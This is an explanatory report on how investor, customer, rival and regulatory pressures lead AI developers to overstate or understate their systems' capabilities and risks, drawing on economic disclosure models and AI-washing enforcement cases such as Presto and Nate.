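# How market confidence shapes public claims about AI capability and danger

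## What shading a claim means, and who is listening

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make public statements about what their systems can do and what harm they might cause. Governments that want an AI industry of their own do the same. Investors, customers, voters and rivals act on what they hear. The speakers know this, so they have reasons to describe AI as stronger, weaker, safer or more dangerous than they believe it is. How often they do this is hard to establish, because an exaggeration and an honest mistake can read the same.

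In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were both heading toward selling shares to the public for the first time. Both are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company about to make such a sale must convince investors that its models are powerful enough to earn back what they cost, and convince customers that the same models are safe to give access to their code and email. Regulators want to know how dangerous the models are.

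Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasts the two companies' announcements. OpenAI said that its new Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic released updated models and stressed that its safeguards would now intervene less often, with 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity.

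Both announcements may have been accurate. Anthropic's customers had complained about refusals, and a company that fixes a fault will naturally mention it. OpenAI said its model had crossed a threshold. Neither text shows that anyone at either company believed otherwise, but both would probably have read much the same if someone had.

### Capability claims, risk claims and shading

A capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can do or how fast systems are improving. A risk claim is a public statement about how likely or severe the harm from an AI system is. One sentence is often both. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that OpenAI engineers used a model called GPT-6 Cyber to develop 948 exploits (ways of turning software flaws into attacks) for the Linux operating system. They also found 81 serious, previously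 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A business that wants to find the flaws in its own software hears a capability claim in those numbers, while a security official hears a risk claim.

Shading a claim means stating, framing, timing or omitting something so that the audience believes something the speaker doesn't. Suppose a company's researchers think their model can finish a day's programming work unaided about half the time. If the company writes its launch post so that readers come away thinking "nearly always", it has shaded the claim, even if every sentence in the post is true. If the researchers themselves believed "nearly always" and were wrong, they made an honest error. Lying is a narrower kind of shading, in which the speaker says something they believe is false. It is also riskier, because a reporter or a court can point to the false sentence.

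Secrecy is harder to classify. A developer whose model has found a way into a bank's systems should not publish the method, and no company is obliged to give its rivals a training recipe. Readers who can see that something has been left out can allow for it. Withholding becomes shading when the speaker knows that the missing information would overturn the impression left by what was published.

It is hard to say what a large company believes, because its thousands of employees may believe different things. The safety researchers may expect trouble that the sales staff have never heard of. A chief executive may sincerely repeat a summary that four layers of managers have each exaggerated slightly. The workable rule is to treat a company's belief as whatever the people who approved the statement knew at the time. This rule is rough, and it excuses a company whose executives deliberately avoid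 learning what their staff know.

### The forms it takes

Shading rarely needs a false sentence because there are so many other ways to do it. The examples here are invented.

- Choice of benchmark (a benchmark is a standard test for comparing models): a company runs its model on ten sets of coding problems and publishes the three on which it beat its rival.
- Omission: a safety summary covers the English-language tests, in which the model refused every dangerous request, and leaves out the Portuguese ones, in which it complied with one in eight.
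- Hedged wording around a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger measures: the testers agree that the model has crossed it, and the company writes that "further study would be needed to determine" whether it has.
- Timing: a company learns of a serious failure on Monday, closes a funding round on Thursday and publishes the failure the week after.
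- Redaction: a company releases an outside tester's report with the favourable conclusion legible and the page of reservations blacked out.
- A warning too general to inform: "our models may behave in unexpected ways", writes a company whose model deleted a customer's records last month.

Each item on the list can also have an innocent explanation. Developers drop a benchmark once all the recent models score close to full marks on it. Investigating an incident can easily take two weeks, whether or not the company is raising money. The blacked-out page may explain how to repeat an attack. Testers who write that they cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold are often being candid, since a model that fails a test may lack the ability or may only have needed better instructions.

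### Audiences and channels

Six audiences matter here. Investors decide whether to buy shares and at what price. Customers decide how much of their work and data to hand over. Staff, many of whom own shares, decide whether to stay. Regulators decide what rules to write and whom to investigate. Rivals decide how fast to move, and foreign governments judge whether they are falling behind.

Speakers reach them through different channels. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, makes this point in a piece about corporate reporting. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* lists system cards, reports that regulators require and incident reports alongside reporting to investors, as tools for different audiences. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests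 and limits.)

| Channel | Main audience | Others who read it closely |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus, the document behind a first public sale of shares | Investors | Regulators, rivals, journalists |
| Risk report, a developer's published assessment of the dangers its models pose | Regulators, safety researchers | Investors, large customers |
| Model documentation, such as a system card | Customers, researchers | Rivals, regulators |
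| Interview or speech | The general public | Staff, investors, foreign governments |
| Official statement by a government | Voters | Foreign governments, developers, investors |

The difficulty for speakers lies in the right-hand column. All five channels are public, so a company cannot tell investors that its model is formidable without regulators hearing it too. A company therefore takes a risk if it flatly contradicts itself across channels, but much less of one if it only varies the emphasis. Readers can also interpret the same wording differently. A specialist who sees that a company published three benchmark results will wonder about the others, but someone buying ten shares on a phone probably won't.

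### How frontier developers raise money in late 2026

Confidence matters so much to these companies because they have promised to spend far more than they earn. Deutscher puts OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of $50 billion, and relays a July report that the company had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate. Growth may close the gap, but until it does, OpenAI has to raise the difference from people who believe it will.

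One way to get the money is a private round, in which a company sells shares to a limited group of funds and other companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion this way in March 2026, from Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others. For its next round, OpenAI hoped in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). When interest fell short, it cut the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by early November. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays a *Financial Times* report in which one financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest.

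The other way is an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public first, in June 2026. It raised $75 billion, which rose to $86 billion after its banks used an option to buy more shares. Anthropic followed on November 19. *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. Up to a fifth of the shares were for retail investors, ordinary people buying for themselves (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

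OpenAI filed its first papers confidentially in June, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, and now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, reports that OpenAI sought the private round partly as a cushion in case the listing slips. OpenAI also wanted to close the round before Anthropic's shares began trading, but did not manage to.

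Nobody knows what such companies are worth, and estimates vary widely. In November 2026 one Anthropic shareholder reportedly suggested aiming for a valuation close to $1 trillion. The offering price implied about $1.5 trillion, the first trades about $2 trillion, and the close that afternoon $1.75 trillion. Some of that movement is normal for a popular new share, because few shares can be traded in the first days. But a commentator in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) also blamed "wildly different opinions" about future profits. When informed people's valuations differ by a factor of two, a persuasive claim about what the next model will do could be worth a lot of money.

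### What a prospectus and a risk factor are

A company that wants to hold an IPO in the United States files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale of shares. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, managers and plans for the money it raises. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that this is often the only place to find such information about a newly public company. SEC staff review the filing and often get the company to revise it, but the bulletin warns that they do not guarantee it is complete or accurate. That responsibility stays with the company and the others who prepared it.

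Those same people gain from a high price, because the company raises more money and the banks that manage the sale typically take a percentage of it. At 980 million shares, each extra dollar on Anthropic's offering price raised another $980 million before fees. The banks also have a reason to keep the price down, since they must sell the shares to clients who want to pay less.

The risk factors section of the prospectus works against this pull towards optimism. US rules require the company to discuss the material risk factors, which are warnings about things that could harm the company and its shareholders. JD Supra defines information as material if there is "a substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule, whose text FindLaw reproduces, discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. The SEC added that language in 2020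 because, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Risk Factor Disclosure Requirements*, it thought "generic, boilerplate risks" were making the sections longer.

The Maryland Attorney General's *How to Read a Prospectus* points out to investors that if the investment goes badly and buyers complain, the company can produce the prospectus as evidence that it told them the important facts. Companies therefore have a reason to write boilerplate, and a risk factor is poor evidence of what a company believes, however strong or slight the warning. A developer that warns of catastrophic harm from its models may be disclosing a real fear, or its lawyers may be protecting it against later complaints. If it mentions a danger in one line among two hundred, it has disclosed the danger while making sure that few people will notice.

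### Telling shading from error

Since the definition depends on what the speaker believed, the best evidence is a private document that differs from the public one, such as an internal test result, a message between executives or an earlier draft. IPOs produce some of these documents. SEC staff send companies comments on their draft filings, and the agency posts the letters no sooner than 20 business days after it clears the offering. For Anthropic's prospectus, that means later in December 2026 at the earliest. Even a damning memo needs careful reading, because it may record one employee's dissent, which the people in charge read and had good grounds to reject. Changes between drafts need the same care, since people revise to fix mistakes as well as to make the text rosier.

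An outside measurement is easier to get but proves less. If an independent tester finds that a model succeeds on 40% of tasks where its developer announced 70%, at least one of them is wrong, or they ran the test under different conditions. To show that the developer shaded its claim, one must also show that it had the lower figure, or strong reason to expect it, before the announcement. When a company corrects its own figure, the question is again when it knew. A company that publishes a correction three days after learning of the error has behaved well, but if it knew for three months and corrected the figure only after a journalist called, the delay needs explaining.

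The remaining kind of evidence is a pattern across many speakers. Suppose twenty companies forecast what their next models will do, and seventeen forecasts turn out too high. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, seventeen or more would be too high about once in 780 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but shading isn't the only alternative. People who found AI companies tend to expect a lot from AI, and sincere optimists overestimate too. They also read the same papers and make the same assumptions, so their errors are not independent. The pattern also doesn't show which of the seventeen, if any, knew better.

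A sharper test compares what the same speaker tells different audiences, because a sincere optimist should be optimistic in front of everyone. Some differences are innocent, since investors and legislators ask different questions. But if a company gives investors a high estimate of what a model can do and gives a legislative committee a low estimate for the same model, with no new test in between, it can't have believed both. Axios expected the public statements of OpenAI and Anthropic to "vacillate between optimistic and cautious" as their listings approached, but swings that follow the test results of new models are ordinary reporting.

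## The economics of saying less or more than you know

Economists have modelled shading since the early 1980s, mostly with share prices and sales pitches in mind. Their models divide claims by whether a listener can check them. A verifiable disclosure comes with evidence, so the speaker can withhold it but cannot fake it. Cheap talk is a claim that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as the two main approaches in the field and adds a case in between, where speakers can lie but lying is costly.

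AI developers make claims of all these kinds. A claim to have a working exploit for a named piece of software is among the most verifiable. A chief executive's forecast that the next model will transform medicine is cheap talk, at least until the model arrives. A benchmark score falls in between, because outsiders can rerun the test on a released model but not on an unreleased one.

### Why silence should count as bad news

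Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can hide any of them but can't misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. A sensible buyer assumes that whatever the salesman hides is very unfavourable. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman published much the same result that year in a paper on warranties.

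Suppose companies' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each company can prove its own value for free. If only companies worth more than 0.9 speak, investors will value a silent company at the average of the rest, which is 0.45. Every silent company worth more than 0.45 then gains by speaking, so it does. The average silent company is now worth 0.225, so those worth more than that speak too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from speaking.

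If AI developers worked under these conditions, no law would need to make them publish safety tests. Customers would treat a missing test as a failed one, so any developer with a passable result would publish it. But Milgrom's argument holds only if disclosure is free, buyers notice when something is missing, and listeners agree on which news is good. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) deals with speakers who are unsure what their audience prefers, for whom saying nothing can be safest. A developer with a dangerous model may be in this position if some listeners would admire the model and others would want it banned.

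### What silence can hide

Proving a claim is usually costly, because a developer may have to pay an outside laboratory or show competitors how it got a result. Robert Verrecchia included such a cost in a 1983 model, which Smith explains in the Stanford University lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

If the companies' values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, companies below some threshold stay silent. Investors value each silent company at the group's average, which is half the threshold. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so its value minus 0.1 equals half its value, and the threshold is 0.2. In Smith's notation, the condition is T − c = E[x | x ≤ T], where T is the threshold, c is the cost of disclosure and the right-hand side is the average value of the silent companies.

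A company worth 0.18 would keep only 0.08 after paying for proof, so it stays silent and accepts the 0.1 that investors give to silent companies. It has nothing shameful to hide, but investors can't tell it from a company worth 0.02. More companies stay silent as the cost of proof rises, and at a cost of 0.5 none disclose. Smith adds that companies would do better to promise in advance never to disclose. Their shares sell for 0.5 on average with or without disclosure, but with disclosure four-fifths of them spend 0.1 on proof.

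In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, proof is again free, but the listener doesn't know whether the speaker has any. Suppose a quarter of the companies hold no evidence about their own value and can't prove that they hold none. Under Dye's condition, as Smith gives it, informed companies worth less than one-third stay silent. Half of the silent companies are then hiding evidence, and the other half have none. Investors value the whole group at one-third, which is more than the companies hiding evidence are worth.

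Safety testing resembles the situation in Dye's model. Outsiders often can't see which tests a developer has run, so a developer with an alarming result can pass for one that never ran the test. Dye's model takes the share of uninformed speakers as given, but a company can increase that share by choosing not to run a test. Publishing a list of the tests run, even without the results, would prevent much of this concealment. Bank stress tests have this advantage because everyone knows which banks took them.

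Smith suggests using Verrecchia's model when managers clearly have the information, as when a company blacks out parts of a contract it must file, and Dye's model for cases like drug trials, where investors can't predict when results will arrive. By that rule, Verrecchia's model would apply to a redacted page in an outside tester's report, and Dye's to an internal evaluation that nobody outside the company has heard of.

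In both models, speakers hide bad news, but real managers often volunteer it. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that such models could not explain how often companies forecast poor results. Managers may want a reputation for candour, fear a lawsuit if they wait, or hope to deter competitors. An AI developer that discloses an embarrassing incident could have any of these motives, or could simply think that people ought to know.

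### Claims that nobody can check

When a speaker can make claims without proof or penalty, a listener has to ask what the speaker wants them to believe. A company that wants the highest possible share price regardless of the truth can't say anything believable about its value, because the worst company would make the same claims as the best. Such claims can only be informative if the speaker and listener share some interests, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a speaker can convey when those interests partly overlap.

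Suppose a developer privately knows how capable its next model will be, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An investor wants to commit an amount that matches the true number. The developer wants the investor to commit 0.1 more than that. This gap is called the bias, and the investor knows its size. If the investor believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each, so exact figures can't be credible.

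Two vague messages can be believed. Suppose the developer says "modest" when the number is below 0.3 and "strong" when it is above. The investor responds with the average of each band, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at 0.3 would like the investor to respond with 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Every other developer prefers the message that matches its number, so nobody gains by lying.

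A third message won't fit. The developer is indifferent at each boundary only if each band is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three bands would need widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. (Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the rule for the mirror-image case, in which the listener wants the higher number and the split falls at 0.7.) Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two messages fail, and the investor learns nothing from what the developer says.

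Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, compares these messages to a manager who says "the project is going well" and gives no details. In Smith's account, such vague optimism can be honest, since it may be the most that the listener would believe. Smith adds that bad news is more precise than good news. In the lecture's example, "modest" narrows the number to a range 0.3 wide, while "strong" leaves a range 0.7 wide. Readers of launch announcements can therefore expect to learn little from the word "powerful", even if the company means it.

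Communication can always fail completely, an outcome economists call babbling. If listeners ignore everything a speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, so the listeners are right to ignore the speaker.

### One statement, two audiences

AI developers usually address more than one audience at a time. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that whether a second audience makes a speaker more honest depends on how the speaker's incentives to mislead each audience combine.

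In this example with invented payoffs, a developer's model is either strong or weak. If the model is strong, the developer gains 3 when investors learn the truth and loses 1 when regulators learn it, because regulators then impose duties on the developer. If the model is weak, the developer loses 1 when investors learn the truth and gains 3 when regulators learn it, because regulators then leave the developer alone. In private, a developer with a weak model would tell investors that it was strong, and one with a strong model would tell regulators that it was weak, so neither audience can believe what a developer tells it privately.

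In public, the developer must tell both audiences the same thing. Telling the truth now brings a net gain of 2 in either case, and both audiences can believe what the developer says. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works only if the two temptations to mislead pull in opposite directions and each is smaller than the gain from honesty with the other audience.

An extra audience can also do harm. Farrell and Gibbons describe a company that could speak credibly to investors alone but would always try to discourage a rival from entering its market. If investors matter more to the company, its public statements stay honest and the rival learns from them too. If the rival matters more, the result is what Farrell and Gibbons call subversion: nobody can trust the public statements, and investors lose information they would have had in private.

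Sometimes the speaker prefers that neither audience learn anything. In another of their examples, a boss knows which of two employees will get a promotion, and each will stay as long as she thinks she has a fair chance. The boss keeps both by not revealing the choice. A developer might likewise keep quiet about how strong its next model is, if investors will keep paying and regulators will keep waiting as long as neither group knows.

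Frank Gigler's 1994 model, which Smith covers in the later lecture, describes a company in a position close to that of an AI developer raising money. The company must sell shares to fund production, and a competitor hears what it tells investors. Good news about demand raises the share price but also leads the competitor to produce more. The company is therefore tempted to overstate demand to investors and understate it to the competitor, so neither could learn anything about demand from what it told them privately. When it speaks publicly, these opposing temptations make broad statements credible, but never precise ones, provided that the sum it must raise is neither too small nor too large.

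### Inflation that fools nobody

In all these models the listener allows for the speaker's motives. Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers may exaggerate even though investors will discount it.

In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for instance by skipping an investment that outsiders can't see. Investors use current profit to forecast future profit, but they know that managers inflate it and subtract the right amount. Each manager takes that subtraction as fixed, so a company whose manager didn't inflate profit would look worse than it was. If investors stopped subtracting, managers would still have a reason to inflate. Stein compares the result to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

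The waste can be large. Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year, a manager will sell a tenth of his shares at today's price, and investors raise their forecast of lasting annual profit by 20 cents for every extra dollar of profit now. An extra dollar of profit today then lifts the company's value by $2, of which the manager collects 20 cents through the shares he sells. He bears only nine-tenths of next year's loss because he keeps only nine-tenths of his shares. By Stein's formula, he will give up as much as $1.47 of profit next year to show an extra $1 this year, while a manager who planned to sell no shares would give up at most $1.10.

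This incentive is stronger for a company that will need to issue new stock, as OpenAI will. Stein was cautious about applying his argument to young companies, because investors can learn little about their future from current profits. Applying it to AI requires assuming that investors forecast from something else, such as benchmark scores or the pace of releases. If they do, developers have reason to put effort into those figures that would do more good elsewhere, even if every investor expects this.

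Investors in Stein's model correct for exaggeration accurately on average, but real investors may not, particularly when a company listed last month and they have no record of its past exaggeration to judge by.

### A warning that rivals can hear

Haotian Ding of Renmin University of China applies this kind of reasoning to AI safety in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). The paper starts from the fact that a warning reaches both defenders, who can fix the danger, and competitors, who may conclude that they are falling behind.

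A laboratory tests its model and sometimes finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. It also knows whether it is "advanced", meaning it has passed a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up. Dangerous findings are more common at advanced laboratories. The laboratory then learns how much a warning would cost, including the expense of outside checks and of removing details that attackers could use. It can publish the warning or stay silent, but it can't invent a danger.

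Defenders who hear the warning patch the vulnerable software. The rival decides whether to bring forward its next big research investment. Proof of the danger gives it a reason to hold back, because rushing now looks riskier. But the warning is also evidence that the sender is advanced, and if it is, the rival has more to gain by catching up.

Consider these values:

- Among laboratories with dangerous findings, 60% are advanced.
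- The rival speeds up if it puts the chance that the sender is advanced above 40%, and is indifferent at exactly 40%.
- A warning brings the laboratory a benefit of 2.8, partly because an accident would hurt it too.
- The cost of a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.
- If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 and any other loses 2.

If the rival never reacted, every laboratory with a cost below 2.8 would warn. Advanced laboratories would issue 60% of the warnings, so the rival would want to speed up after all. If the rival always reacted, advanced laboratories would lose 4 to gain 2.8, so they would keep quiet. Every warning would then come from a laboratory with no great lead, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

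The only stable outcome lies between these. Ding shows that when the benefit b is below a certain level b†, the rival speeds up after a fraction b/b† of warnings. That level is

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u),

where K_H and K_L are the losses of advanced and other laboratories, q is the 60% and u is the 40%. Here b† comes to 5.6, so the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced laboratory then expects to lose 2 by warning and does so only if its cost is below 0.8, which happens 8% of the time. The others expect to lose 1 and warn 18% of the time.

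Of 1,000 laboratories with dangerous findings, the 600 advanced ones send 48 warnings and the other 400 send 72. Advanced laboratories therefore send 40% of the warnings. At that share, the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, so it can speed up some of the time. Counting only published warnings would underestimate how many dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories. Of the 880 laboratories that stay silent, 720 would have done so even without a rival, because reporting cost too much. The other 160 stay silent because they fear the rival.

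#### Paying for warnings, or keeping them private

Rewarding laboratories that warn, with money, legal protection or good publicity, can lead a rival to accelerate more often. Raising the benefit from 2.8 to 4.2 increases warnings from 120 to 180, but the rival now speeds up after three-quarters of them, or 135 times, up from 60. Advanced laboratories still send exactly 40% of the warnings, so an official who checked only the number and quality of the warnings would think the policy had succeeded and not notice that the race had sped up.

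Ding also finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of accidents, even though they provoke rivals, if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. This is because a laboratory wouldn't issue a warning that made its own position more dangerous. Outside rewards remove this guarantee. In Ding's own illustration, which uses different values, a modest subsidy makes everyone safer, but a large one leaves the world more at risk than if nobody could warn.

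A confidential channel to defenders works better. If a private report in the first example brings a benefit of 2.4, slightly less than a public warning because it reaches fewer defenders, the rival speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. Advanced laboratories report 24% of their dangerous findings, about half of those privately, and other laboratories report 26%, all in public. In Ding's illustration, adding such a channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

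#### What the results depend on

This depends largely on whether the rival can still close the lead. If it can't, news of the sender's progress discourages the rival, and Ding notes that the selection reverses. Smith's first lecture lists technological progress among the kinds of good news that may lead competitors to produce less, in which case companies would want to announce it. Finding out whether AI developers are chasing each other or giving up takes evidence from the industry, not just a model. Ding points to OpenAI, which by its own account began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough.

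Advanced laboratories must also have more to lose from pursuit than other laboratories do, the rival must be willing to speed up after a randomly chosen dangerous finding, and the confidential channel must not leak. The share of advanced senders stays fixed only if all rivals have the same tipping point. If rivals differ, a subsidy raises that share a little, though warnings and accelerations still rise together. Mandatory public reporting has its own drawback here, because the rival would see every finding, put the chance that the sender is advanced at 60%, and always speed up.

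Ding offers no data on how often any of this happens. He uses Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos model as an illustration and grants that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's schedule. Rivals in Ding's theoretical model have to infer an AI system's ability, but Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning, so its rivals could read about Mythos's ability directly.

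### Which way claims should lean

The models suggest the following leanings if each pressure acted alone. A speaker would gain from each leaning, but many will resist the temptation or never notice it.

| Pressure | Capability claims | Risk claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | Stronger | Ambiguous: lower if investors fear lawsuits or delays, higher if they take danger as a sign of strength |
| Fundraising | Stronger, most of all just before a sale of shares | Ambiguous for the same reason, though lawyers will add general warnings |
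| Customers | Stronger | Lower for harm to the customer; ambiguous for dangers that the product could help defend against |
| National prestige | Stronger | Lower for the country's own systems, higher for foreign ones |
| Rivals | Weaker if they could catch up, stronger if a big lead would discourage them | Lower or silent if they could catch up, higher if a big lead would discourage them |
| Regulation | Weaker near any threshold that brings new duties | Usually lower; higher if the developer expects rules to burden its competitors more |

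Most of the ambiguous cells are in the risk column because danger and capability tend to occur together. A model that can break into a bank can probably also help the bank find the holes in its defences. News of danger is therefore partly good news for investors, and its effect on the share price depends on whether the good news outweighs the bad.

Suppose investors value an advanced developer at $100 billion and any other at $40 billion. A quarter of developers have a dangerous finding, and it always becomes public. Of the developers with such a finding, 60% are advanced, compared with 20% of the rest. Before any news, investors think a given developer has a 30% chance of being advanced. After it warns of a dangerous finding, they raise that to 60%, which adds $18 billion to its value. Its earlier value already reflected a 25% chance of a dangerous finding. If investors expect such a finding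 to cost its developer $10 billion in delays and lawsuits, the warning raises the company's value by $10.5 billion overall. If they expect it to cost $30 billion, the value falls by $4.5 billion.

A developer that cares only about its share price would want its models to sound dangerous below the $24 billion threshold and safe above it. A new liability law or one expensive accident could move a company across that threshold without any change in the model or in what its researchers believe about it.

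## How share prices and fundraising reward overstated capability

A high valuation lets a start-up raise money and hire staff while giving up less of the company. Suppose a start-up wants to raise $10 million. If investors think the business is worth $40 million before their money goes in, they will want a fifth of it in return. If a more impressive account of the technology persuades them that the business is worth $90 million, they will accept a tenth. Start-ups also pay staff partly in shares, and at the higher valuation an engineer's $500,000 of stock is half as large a share of the company. Suppliers of chips and data centres also sign long contracts more readily with a customer who looks able to raise more money later.

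The cash, staff and computing power then improve the product. A claim that was false when the founder made it may therefore come true because investors believed it. This lets founders exaggerate with a fairly clear conscience and makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they were lying or just premature.

### Raising money before anyone checks

The temptation to overstate what a product can do is greatest for a founder who is about to run out of cash. If her app doesn't work yet, she might have a 30% chance of raising her next round by describing it honestly and an 80% chance by saying it already works. If she didn't raise the round, the company would close and she would get nothing. If she did, her engineers would have a 40% chance of making the app work before anyone checked, and her shares would then be worth $50 million.

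If the founder is honest, she makes $6 million on average (30% × 40% × $50 million). If she exaggerates, she makes $16 million on average, minus whatever she loses if the engineers fail and investors find out. The chance of that is 48%, so she gains by exaggerating unless exposure would cost her more than about $21 million. If she can also sell $3 million of her own shares during the round, that threshold rises to about $24 million. Many founders would still refuse to exaggerate, but those who refuse are also more likely to go out of business.

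The managers in Stein's model inflate this year's profit because investors expect them to, but they still bear most of the cost next year. The prospect of a later cost doesn't deter a founder from overstating what its AI can do if the company would otherwise close before then.

Some investors don't check AI claims carefully, even though they know companies can gain from overstating them. In *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, Weiner (2026), a securities lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes private equity funds that compete for few deals and feel pressure to invest their money. Testing AI claims takes specialist knowledge, and a fund that insists on testing them may lose the deal to one that doesn't.

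### What a new name was worth in the dot-com boom

In the late 1990s a company could raise its share price without making any claim about its technology. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) is an event study of companies that changed their names to internet-style names ending in ".com". It measured the abnormal return, which is a share's return around the announcement minus the return otherwise expected. Over the ten days around the announcement, the abnormal return added up to about 74%, so in a flat market a company worth $100 million would have gained roughly $74 million.

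The gain was about the same whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and the shares did not fall back afterwards. Rau writes on his website that investors in hot markets "go crazy" and buy firms with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry.

Shares in companies that were already online rose at least as much after the name change as shares in companies that weren't. This is evidence against the kinder reading, that investors took the new name as a sign of a real plan to move online, because a company already online had less to announce. The result comes from a boom, and investors in a calmer market might have ignored the new name.

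### The AI washing cases

AI washing means overstating to investors or customers how much, or how well, a product uses AI. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers over it. Between 2019 and 2023, Delphia told clients that it fed their data into an AI that could predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia had no such AI. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found these claims false too.

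Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings. Both firms were selling advice rather than their own shares, and the SEC did not say in its announcement how much business the claims brought in.

#### Presto Automation

Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto said in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the system eliminated human order taking. It also told investors that the system completed more than 95% of orders without intervention.

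In the version Presto built itself, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed them about 70% of the time. Presto was using another company's technology at its largest customer and had not made clear to investors how heavily it relied on that technology.

For its 95% figure, Presto counted an order as free of intervention if the restaurant's own staff didn't touch it, no matter how much a worker abroad had done. Presto may not have meant to mislead anyone at first. Restaurant owners buy such a system to save on staff, so this is the right measure for them. But investors need to know whether Presto must hire more people each time it adds a restaurant, and they couldn't learn that from the figure. In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that the company was quoting the figure to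 investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto raised about $55.5 million in a share sale alongside the merger that took it public in September 2022, and another $9.5 million in May 2023. The SEC ordered the company not to break the law again but, taking its poor finances into account, imposed no fine. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, which required no proof of intent. The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking the accuracy of its filings, so carelessness may explain part of what happened.

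#### Nate

Nate made a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any retailer's website with one tap. In a civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases when contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were completing them by hand.

In February 2020, one investor asked how often a human had to step in. Saniger answered that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% on the most important sites. He attached conditions, such as ignoring failed credit cards and assuming a representative set of users. The SEC says people were completing virtually every order at the time. The investor put in $4 million five weeks later, and another fund had just done the same.

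In June 2021 an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a second round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors. According to the complaint, he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations so that test purchases would go through, and gave them a list of potential investors whose orders they should complete quickly.

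Nobody outside the company exposed any of this until June 2022, when the news site The Information published an article questioning Nate's use of AI. By then the claim had gone unexposed for more than two years, through two rounds of funding. Nate then failed to raise a third round and closed in January 2023, with its money gone.

In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that Saniger had been charged with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC also wants him to repay his gains, pay a penalty and never again run a public company. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

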